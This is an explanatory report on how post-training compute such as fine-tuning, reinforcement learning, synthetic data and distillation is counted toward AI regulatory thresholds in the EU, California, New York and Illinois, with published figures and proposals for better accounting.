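# Measuring post-training compute for AI regulation: who can count it, and when they know the total

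## What is post-training compute, and why do regulators count it?

Post-training compute is the arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model after its first large training run has ended. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have set stricter duties for AI models whose training took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. In all four places, the total includes at least part of this later work, so a company needs to know its total to know which duties apply. The operations in the first run are fairly easy to count, but the later work is harder to count because it comes in many pieces, and more than one company may do them.

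### From pre-training to later updates

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training changes those numbers. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest run, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and the training software adjusts the weights to make each error a little smaller. Each adjustment, or parameter update, needs a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The resulting model has broad abilities but is still poor at following instructions.

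Post-training turns a pre-trained model into a usable product. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on chosen examples, such as requests paired with good answers. This works the same way as pre-training but uses far less data. Preference training often comes next. People, or another model, pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer uses those choices to train the model towards the preferred kind of answer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a second model to predict which answer people would pick, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

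Reinforcement learning can also work without human judgements when a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A grader scores the rollouts, and the parameter updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating a rollout takes only forward passes, while learning from it also takes backward passes. A developer may discard some rollouts, and whether the compute used to generate them counts towards a legal total depends on the counting rules.

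Developers repeat these stages, reorder them, and return to them after release to fix a fault or add a skill. The EU normally treats the result as the same model. Under Section 2.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. It includes any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after the model reaches the market. The provider is the party that places the model on the market under its name and carries the legal duties. Different considerations apply when another company modifies the model.

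### What a FLOP measures

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP counts the total work done, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP, one of the EU's thresholds, would take about 53,000 A100s a week, and 10^26 FLOP would take ten times as many. Real jobs run below peak speed, so they need more chips or more time.

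Regulators can use a single compute threshold in place of separate limits on model size and data because, as the European Commission notes in Section 2.1, a model's training compute is typically proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. The three US states count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU counts only floating-point operations. Most training now uses floating-point arithmetic, so the difference matters little for now.

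### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler's paper is the fullest early statement of the case for compute thresholds. They wrote it just after the United States adopted a threshold in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, and the EU adopted one in its AI Act.

Much of their argument is about timing. A regulator that wants precautions in place during training, such as protection against theft of the weights, needs a test that works before the model exists. Nobody can run a capability evaluation on an untrained model or count the users of an unreleased one. But a developer can estimate compute in advance from the planned architecture and the amount of data, and has good reason to, because a leading training run can take tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. Recital 112 of the EU Act likewise gives the "upfront allocation of compute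 resources" as the reason providers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. Lower loss tends to come with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if it is misused or fails in wide use. The link to capability also discourages developers from using less compute just to stay under the threshold, because with the same methods they would get a weaker model. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can check compute use without seeing the model's design or data, and that the measure spares small firms because compute is expensive. On their deliberately optimistic assumption of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, 10^25 operations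 cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, for the chips alone.

California later wrote very similar criteria into law. According to AGORA's copy of the state's frontier AI act, *California SB 53* (2025), the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the act covers them, how complicated the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify its result.

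Compute is still not a good measure of danger, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. It correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each of those links is loose. Algorithms also improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces more capability every year. Heim and Koessler were writing partly in reply to Sara Hooker, who had argued in 2024 that compute was a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They proposed using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. Evaluations of the model itself should then be used to decide which safeguards it needs. The EU rules partly follow this design. A provider above 10^25 FLOP may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk (Section 2.3.3 of the guidelines), and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk (Section 2.3.4). The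 definitions in the state laws have no such exceptions. A foundation model, meaning a broadly trained and adaptable one, is a "frontier model" once its compute passes 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, but lawmakers included post-training as well. Heim and Koessler argued that the scaling laws described pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much, on the evidence they had in 2024. They also thought fine-tuning was impractical to measure, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Recital 111 of the EU Act nonetheless counts compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The state laws include later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Heim and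 Koessler presumed that the EU included post-training because it adds capability, and they conceded that pre-training might one day matter less to what a model can do. If that happens, counting only pre-training will miss a growing part of what the threshold is supposed to detect, though including post-training gives up some of the ease of measurement and early warning that made compute attractive.

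### The thresholds

All three states impose their heaviest duties only on "large" frontier developers, those whose combined gross revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Law | Threshold | Main consequence | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
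| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | As above |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | In force from 1 January 2027 |
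| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The two EU thresholds differ in legal weight. The 10^25 threshold is in Article 51(2) of the Act and creates a presumption. The 10^23 threshold is only an "indicative criterion" in Section 2.1 of the guidelines, which do not bind providers, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is therefore not a general-purpose model, even though it exceeds the 10^23 threshold.

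The guidelines probably have no 2026 edition. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes. The Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025, and *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still relied on the July 2025 text in October 2026. Section 3 of the guidelines refers to a Section 3.3 that does not exist, and some paragraph references are also wrong, so it is safer to cite the text by section or annex.

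US states have converged on similar definitions of a frontier model. New York's legislature first passed a different bill, then replaced it with a version close to California's, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same 10^26 figure for the finished Illinois act. The split start dates for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

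The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the states', so it covers more models. Rijo reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number above 10^26 FLOP at "only a handful" and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

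### Who holds the number

Up to five parties may be involved, and each knows something different.

- The developer trains the model and normally has the fullest records. It is often the provider in the EU sense too, but that term also covers a company that has a model developed for it and sells it under its own name. The state laws apply to whoever "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model.
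- A downstream modifier further trains a model that another company developed. It can count its own work but may have no figure for the original.
- A cloud host rents out chips on which customers run their own code. It knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, though not necessarily what they were computing.
- A training service runs fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for a customer through an interface. The customer supplies the examples or the scoring rule. The service operates the chips, so it may have the count that its customer lacks.
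- The regulator starts with nothing and depends on what the others report or what it can demand. In the EU this is the Commission's AI Office, which sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

An invented example shows how a model's training compute can be spread over separate stages. In January a developer books a single cluster and pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is one job with one budget, and the developer knew its size before it began. In April the same team runs supervised fine-tuning (10^23 FLOP) and preference training (4 × 10^23 FLOP). In May it runs reinforcement learning on mathematics and code (1.2 × 10^25 FLOP). The model goes on sale in June with a total of 9.25 × 10^25 FLOP, below the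 10^26 threshold in the state laws.

In September the developer hires a contractor to run more reinforcement learning on rented chips, so that the model also learns to operate office software. That job takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If all of it counts, the total reaches 1.015 × 10^26, and the model crosses the threshold about five-sixths of the way through the contractor's run. None of the later jobs exceeds an eighth of the threshold by itself. The cloud host recorded September's chip-hours and the contractor has its own logs, but neither has the figures for January to May. Only the developer could add up all five jobs, and it did not know there would be a fifth when it planned the first.

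## How much compute does post-training use, and what does it buy?

In the invented example, post-training used about 27% as much compute as pre-training. Most published figures for real models are lower, between 0.2% and a little over 10%, and they have risen since late 2024. Few developers publish compute figures for both stages, and the leading American companies usually publish neither, so outsiders can only estimate the totals for those companies' models. A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that at least some of these estimates were several times too high.

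### Published figures

Four technical reports allow a comparison. The newest, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), describes a model for Indian languages. The other three come from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). R1 and V3 have the same pre-training figure because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pre-trained base.

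| Model | Pre-training, GPU-hours | Post-training, GPU-hours | Post-training as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian-language model, October 2026 | About 35,000, on top of an existing base | About 18,000 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | – | – | More than 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2,664,000 | About 147,000 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2,664,000 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

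The 51% is misleading because the developer started from an already pre-trained model, and the 35,000 GPU-hours cover only the additional pre-training. Almost all the post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning (RL) run took 763 GPU-hours, about 2% of the pre-training figure. The list covers only the runs that led to the released model, so it omits tests, retries, discarded runs and the computing used to translate training data.

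DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 is a minimum, and it refers to pre-training "cost", which could mean chip-hours, money or FLOP.

The R1 figure has three parts. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model, and the same chips for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. It used another 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning examples. Excluding R1-Zero lowers the share from 5.5% to 1.7%, so the choice of which runs to count changes the result about threefold. V3 has a similar problem. Part of its post-training taught it to reason using a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for V3's post-training can hardly include training that model.

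GPU-hours also measure chip time rather than arithmetic. A model generates rollouts one token at a time, which usually leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A GPU-hour of RL therefore tends to involve fewer FLOP than a GPU-hour of pre-training, so the shares in the table probably overstate the FLOP shares wherever RL makes up much of the work.

The final run is only part of the compute a developer uses for post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that post-training took about nine days. The team ran each stage several times with different settings, because there is less theory to guide the choice than in pre-training. It also had to test many intermediate versions, which takes a lot of compute because reasoning models give long answers. Pre-training still took most of the GPU-hours.

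For some models, a small amount of post-training compute can decide which rules apply. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses 49 billion parameters for each token (a fragment of text) and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the common rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training that used just over 3% as much compute would take the total past the EU's 10^25 threshold, and DeepSeek had reported more than 10% for V3.2. The rule is approximate, so the model may have passed the threshold during pre-training.

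The compute used in V4's post-training is also hard to add up. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, using supervised fine-tuning and then RL. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions. This final model depends on all of the specialists' training, although it contains none of their weights.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

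OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this could happen. Until about September 2024, Epoch writes, most language models used 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Developers then found better ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute improved models at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it required far less additional compute because post-training was only about 1% of the total.

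Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pre-training to the same overall performance. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and post-training rises from 1% to 10% of pre-training even though the company spends no more on it. So a higher share can come from a smaller base model as well as from more RL.

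Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or to keep training a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Scaling up RL takes many experiments, which run more slowly on a large model, and high-quality training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025.

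The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Epoch did not expect the pattern to last. By one estimate it cites, developers could scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Once post-training makes up a large part of total compute, tripling it nearly triples the total. Before GPT-6 came out, Epoch therefore predicted that it would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. DeepSeek's figures suggest slower growth, from 5.5% for R1 to above 10% for V3.2 eleven months later, though the second figure is only a lower bound.

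### How reliable are outside estimates?

Epoch AI adds a model's pre-training and post-training compute, giving each FLOP equal weight, according to its joint article with writers from Google DeepMind's newsletter AI Policy Perspectives. Its total leaves out supporting work such as generating synthetic data. The EU counts synthetic data generation, so Epoch's total can be lower than the legal one. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, the article estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training.

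Epoch often has to guess the inputs from similar models. Its GPT-4.5 example uses a pre-training cost of $200 million, but Epoch says in a note that it expects the real cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4, a rival model. Epoch also says that the tenfold saving from reasoning methods is a rough figure based on limited data and that it varies by benchmark. It estimates that the added training for o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though it is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

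The joint article estimates, without showing the calculation, that R1-Zero's RL used one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. That is almost certainly too high. DeepSeek's own figures, which offer a rare check on such an estimate, show that RL took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. For both figures to be right, each chip would have had to do about five times as many operations per hour during RL as during pre-training, which is very unlikely because generating rollouts uses the chips inefficiently.

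Even outsiders who know what a run cost can be far off in estimating its compute. Suppose a company spent $60 million renting Nvidia H100 chips. At $4 an hour and 30% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that buys about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour and 50% of peak speed in the faster 8-bit arithmetic, it buys about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but only the second puts the model above the US states' threshold.

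### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Outsiders can check their estimates against this statement. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported it the next day in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, McCandlish then clarified on X that the figure includes post-training and RL. Some accounts credit the statement to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published a separate article on 4 December.

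The statement does not give a total for any model or say which models are below 10^26. "Most" allows for exceptions, which Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks probably include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. McCandlish also did not explain how Anthropic counts. "Including post-training" could cover every rollout or only those the model learned from, and it might or might not cover synthetic data, abandoned runs and the training of teacher models. A model close to 10^26 could be above or below that threshold depending on the method.

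The disclosure still showed that some outside estimates were far off. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is at least three times too high for any that turn out to be below the 10^26 line. Nesov had inferred this from prices, profit margins and available chips. To fit the new information, Nesov now assumes a smaller model, less training data for its size, a different number format and less efficient use of chips when serving customers. Several other combinations of assumptions would fit equally well. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

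McCandlish also said, according to IT之家, that a threshold of 10^26 used alone could miss some highly capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, which is also the EU's threshold for systemic risk. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it cannot see their figures.

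### Does the total track capability?

The case against a single compute total starts with how much capability RL can add for the compute it uses. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that pre-training loss, or prediction error, does not depend on the later RL stage. So if two models have the same loss but very different test scores, later training probably explains much of the difference. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several such cases from Kaplan's data, scored on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (a loss of 0.876 against 0.902) but scores lower (137 against 149). Small gaps in score may mean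 little, because the tests had different set-ups, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions.

The joint article by Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers compares such gains with the compute they required. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 at its highest setting scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, they scored 50% and 95%. If Epoch's estimate of less than 10% extra compute is right, using that compute for more pre-training instead would have barely changed these scores. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 RL steps. Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models appeared, the best scores on its own capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

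Part of this comes from the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer, because they think for longer, and no training total includes that compute. Even so, one FLOP of RL has clearly added more capability than one FLOP of extra pre-training in several important cases. A total that treats them alike can rank models in the wrong order, as it probably does with GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. A developer could also stay well under a threshold and build a model with the abilities the threshold is meant to cover.

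Nobody has found a weight for RL compute that holds from one model to the next, which makes it hard to apply the obvious remedy of counting it more heavily. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used small chess-playing models to study how best to split a fixed compute budget between pre-training and RL. They pre-trained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on worked examples and then used RL on chess puzzles. With small budgets, the best split put nearly all the compute into pre-training, because RL achieved little on a weak base. As the budget for their 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%.

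Over the range they tested, the gains from RL followed a simple formula:

R(C) = R_ref + B × log10(C / C_ref)

R is the model's score after RL with compute C, and R_ref is its score at a reference amount C_ref. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, B, so each further point takes more compute than the last. B also depends on the base model, and grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of pre-training data. The gain from a FLOP of RL therefore depends on the quality of the base model and how much RL it has already had. It also depends on how the model is tested. RL made a model's first answer more likely to be right, but did much less to raise the chance that at least one of sixteen answers was right. More pre-training was often the better use of compute for raising that chance.

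The chess models are tiny, with pre-training budgets of at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/150,000 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematics, but with a billion parameters it is also far smaller than frontier models. The simplified mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives a somewhat different result, in which the best share of compute for RL first rises with the budget and then falls, and pre-training always gets the largest share.

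Within RL, a developer can use the same amount of compute for a larger model, more rollouts, more parameter updates or a better grader. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends that researchers report this breakdown alongside the total, because the total doesn't show how the compute was used. A regulator could ask for the same breakdown without changing the threshold.

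Defenders of a single total, such as Heim and Koessler, reply that it is only a filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Despite its criticisms, the joint article accepts this argument and expects the most capable models to keep coming from the companies that spend the most on compute. Kaplan warns that limiting only pre-training could push developers towards more RL, which may carry greater risks. A legal threshold that ignored RL would create the same incentive, so there is a reason to count post-training.

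The filter argument is stronger when a threshold catches a weak model than when it misses a strong one. An evaluation can show that the weak model is harmless, and the developer has lost only some time and money, but nobody is obliged to evaluate a strong model that the threshold misses. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the 10^26 threshold now misses strong models, and the state laws, unlike the EU's rules, have no other way to catch them. Lowering the states' threshold to 10^25 would catch more harmless models, which evaluations can clear, and miss fewer dangerous ones. Even that threshold would need revising as algorithms improve.

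## Which operations do the rules say to count?

In the EU, which operations count depends on the threshold a developer is checking. Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines sets a narrow count for ordinary general-purpose models and a much wider one for models that pose, or may pose, systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois each rely on a single sentence that names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) but doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded rollouts or the other models that help with training.

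### The two EU counts

For the 10^23 threshold, providers use the narrow count, which is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". They use the wide count, cumulative training compute, for models with systemic risk and for any model they are checking to see whether it has passed 10^25. If the wide count applied only to models with systemic risk, the rule would be circular, because a provider would need to know a model's status before choosing the count used to determine it. One model can therefore have two correct totals. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

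The narrow count is hard to apply to RL because Annex A.1 leaves open whether generating rollouts contributes "directly" to the parameter updates that follow.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) used almost the same phrase in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and interpreted it broadly. They would count any computation that updates the final model's weights. They would also count any that creates training inputs which depend on the model's current state, and this includes rollouts. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move took about 10^11, so leaving out the search would make the total more than 500 times smaller. But the study doesn't represent the Commission's position, so a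 provider can't be sure that the Commission interprets its own phrase this way.

### What goes into the cumulative count

The wide count is based on recital 111 of the AI Act, which explains what Article 51(2) means by the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. The recital covers activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission thought a complete list was not feasible because methods change too quickly. As a general rule, it wants providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

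This is slightly different from the recital, which is about what the developer intended. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is meant to make it safer, but the Commission wants providers to count that compute because it directly updates the weights. The recital also covers only compute used before deployment, while under Section 2.3.2 of the guidelines, providers should monitor the total throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. A provider whose model passed 10^25 only through later updates could argue that, under the recital, those updates don't count. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, and until it does, the Commission will enforce its own reading.

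The most specific rule covers synthetic data. If a model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that generated it, including those for data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to select the best ones.

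The total can change a great deal depending on whether the provider counts generating samples, and whether it includes the samples it discards. If generating one sample takes one unit of compute, training on it takes about three, because the forward pass takes one and the backward pass about two. Generating 100 samples and training on 10 of them then takes about 130 units. The total would be about 40 if the provider counted generation only for the 10 samples it kept, and about 30 if it counted only training.

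Annex A.1 doesn't mention rollouts, but the example almost certainly covers them, because they are training data that a model generated and developers rarely publish them. Developers discard many rollouts, often because every attempt at a task got the same score and comparing them would teach the model nothing. By the Commission's reasoning, the discarded rollouts count too.

The Commission could instead have left out the generation of any synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, as Erben and colleagues recommended. One of their reasons was that a company making its own data would otherwise have a higher total than one buying the same data. They would still count RL loops, although they admitted they had little information about how developers train reasoning models.

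The European Commission's draft *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) counted the compute used to generate synthetic data. It allowed documented estimates where a provider had bought a data set, or made one with another company's model, and so might not know how many samples had been rejected. The final annex has no such passage, so buyers have only the general permission to estimate within a 30% margin. That margin may be hard to meet, because a seller that kept one sample in ten used five times as much compute per kept sample as one that kept half.

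The last rule on what to include is that if a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts a new model from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts. The Commission does not explain how to count merged models that share a base. Erben and colleagues suggest counting the base once and adding each model's further training, which seems the only sensible approach, since the base was trained only once.

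### What providers may leave out

Annex A.1 gives six examples of compute that providers need not count. The Commission warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

- **Public synthetic data.** A provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.
- **Purely diagnostic work**, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
- **Work that helps only through what people learn from it**, such as exploratory research, or a failed synthetic data experiment whose results the developer discards.
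- **Training a parent model for distillation.** In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the parent or teacher).
- **Training auxiliary models**, such as a reward model, which scores rollouts, or a value function, which predicts how well a rollout will score.
- **Recomputed activations.** To save memory, training software often deletes intermediate results and calculates them again for the backward pass. This is real work for the chip, but it adds nothing to the model.

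The exclusions for teachers and reward models cover only their training. If a teacher generates 10 million private examples for a student, the forward passes that produce them count as synthetic data generation. Scoring rollouts with a reward model isn't on either list, but it probably counts under the general rule because the scores determine how the weights change. Scoring can take a lot of compute when the reward model is a large language model that reasons before giving a score.

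Distillation can greatly reduce a total. The provider of a model like DeepSeek's V4, which learned from several specialist models, is allowed to leave out the specialists' own training because the specialists are parent models. If DeepSeek had averaged the specialists' weights instead, all of that training would count. The two methods serve much the same purpose, so a developer near 10^25 has a reason unrelated to quality or safety to prefer distillation.

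The line between discarded data and a failed experiment is also unclear. A developer who keeps 10 samples out of 100 must count all 100, but one who rejects the whole batch as a failure may count none. Annex A.1 doesn't define the unit, which could be a batch, a task or an entire run. The same problem arises when a team tries several settings for one stage in separate runs, as the Olmo 3 team did. The rejected runs resemble the 90 discarded samples, because the team needed them to find the best run, but they also resemble exploratory work, which helps only through what people learn from it. Treating them as exploratory work is probably right, because the 100-sample rule is about data, but a regulator could reasonably argue for treating them like the discarded samples.

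The exclusion for public data has a more obvious weakness, because it applies to any publicly accessible synthetic data, whoever made it. A developer could spend 10^24 FLOP generating a data set, publish it, train on it and leave that compute out of its total. Few developers are likely to do this with their best data, because publishing it would also help competitors.

### The sentence in the state laws

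California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Post-training therefore counts even if it happens months after pre-training.

The governor vetoed SB 1047, California's previous attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that fine-tuning mattered under that bill only if the starting model had already taken more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer could have pre-trained a model just below the threshold and then fine-tuned it well past 10^26 without the bill applying. SB 53 closes that gap by adding the operations from pre-training and fine-tuning together.

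SB 53 doesn't define "material". The word could limit only the catch-all phrase about other modifications, or it could imply that fine-tuning and RL also count only when they are substantial. The word "any" favours the first reading, so a developer should probably count even small fine-tuning runs.

The act also leaves open how much of the work around an update belongs to "reinforcement learning". Generating and scoring rollouts are steps in RL on any ordinary description, so both probably count, whether or not the developer keeps the rollouts. Training a separate reward model is more doubtful, because it prepares for RL and changes a different model's weights. Generating synthetic data is more doubtful still, because a developer could argue that it is neither part of the original training run nor a modification of a model. A state could answer that the definition lists what the total must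 include but doesn't limit it to those items. California has published nothing like Annex A.1 to settle such questions.

New York's final text and Illinois's engrossed bill (the version that passed its first chamber) use nearly the same sentence, so the same doubts apply to them. New York's first version, which its legislature passed in June 2025, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The final text omits that clause.

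Removing the distillation provision matters because distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability for far less compute. Under the first version, a student that cost $6 million to train would have been a frontier model if its teacher was one. Under the final version, it's a frontier model only if its own total exceeds 10^26 operations, and the definition doesn't add the teacher's training to that total. The EU also leaves out the teacher's training, but the Commission can still designate a capable student as posing systemic risk.

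### Three proposals for a better count

The oldest of the three is *Measuring Training Compute*, published in May 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. It recommends leaving out recomputed activations and discarded versions of a model. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result further, the Forum would treat it as one model and count the compute from all of that training. A chatbot and a safety filter that run side by side would count as two models. The Forum also wants developers to report only the best variant of each foundation model in a given period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would take a lot of resources for little extra information.

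Its reason for ignoring discarded versions is that the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. This is true of the weights but ignores the effect of selection. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the best can expect a better model than one who trains a single version, yet both would report one run. The principles are also a poor guide to post-training today because they predate the first reasoning models and don't mention rollouts, reward models, synthetic data or distillation.

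Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, have the opposite concern, that developers will move work into whatever category the rules exempt. They would count all the compute a developer spends on a project. That includes abandoned branches and evaluations that did not affect the released weights, so it goes further than counting everything upstream of the final model. It also includes training a teacher model. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out its teacher, R1.

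They make two exceptions. Developers may leave out free, open resources made by others, though a regulator might still count anything the developer itself released in the previous six months or so. That would close the gap in the EU's rule on public data. Developers may also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules don't discourage safety work. To claim this exemption, a developer would have to show in an auditable, itemised report that the work doesn't also make the model more capable.

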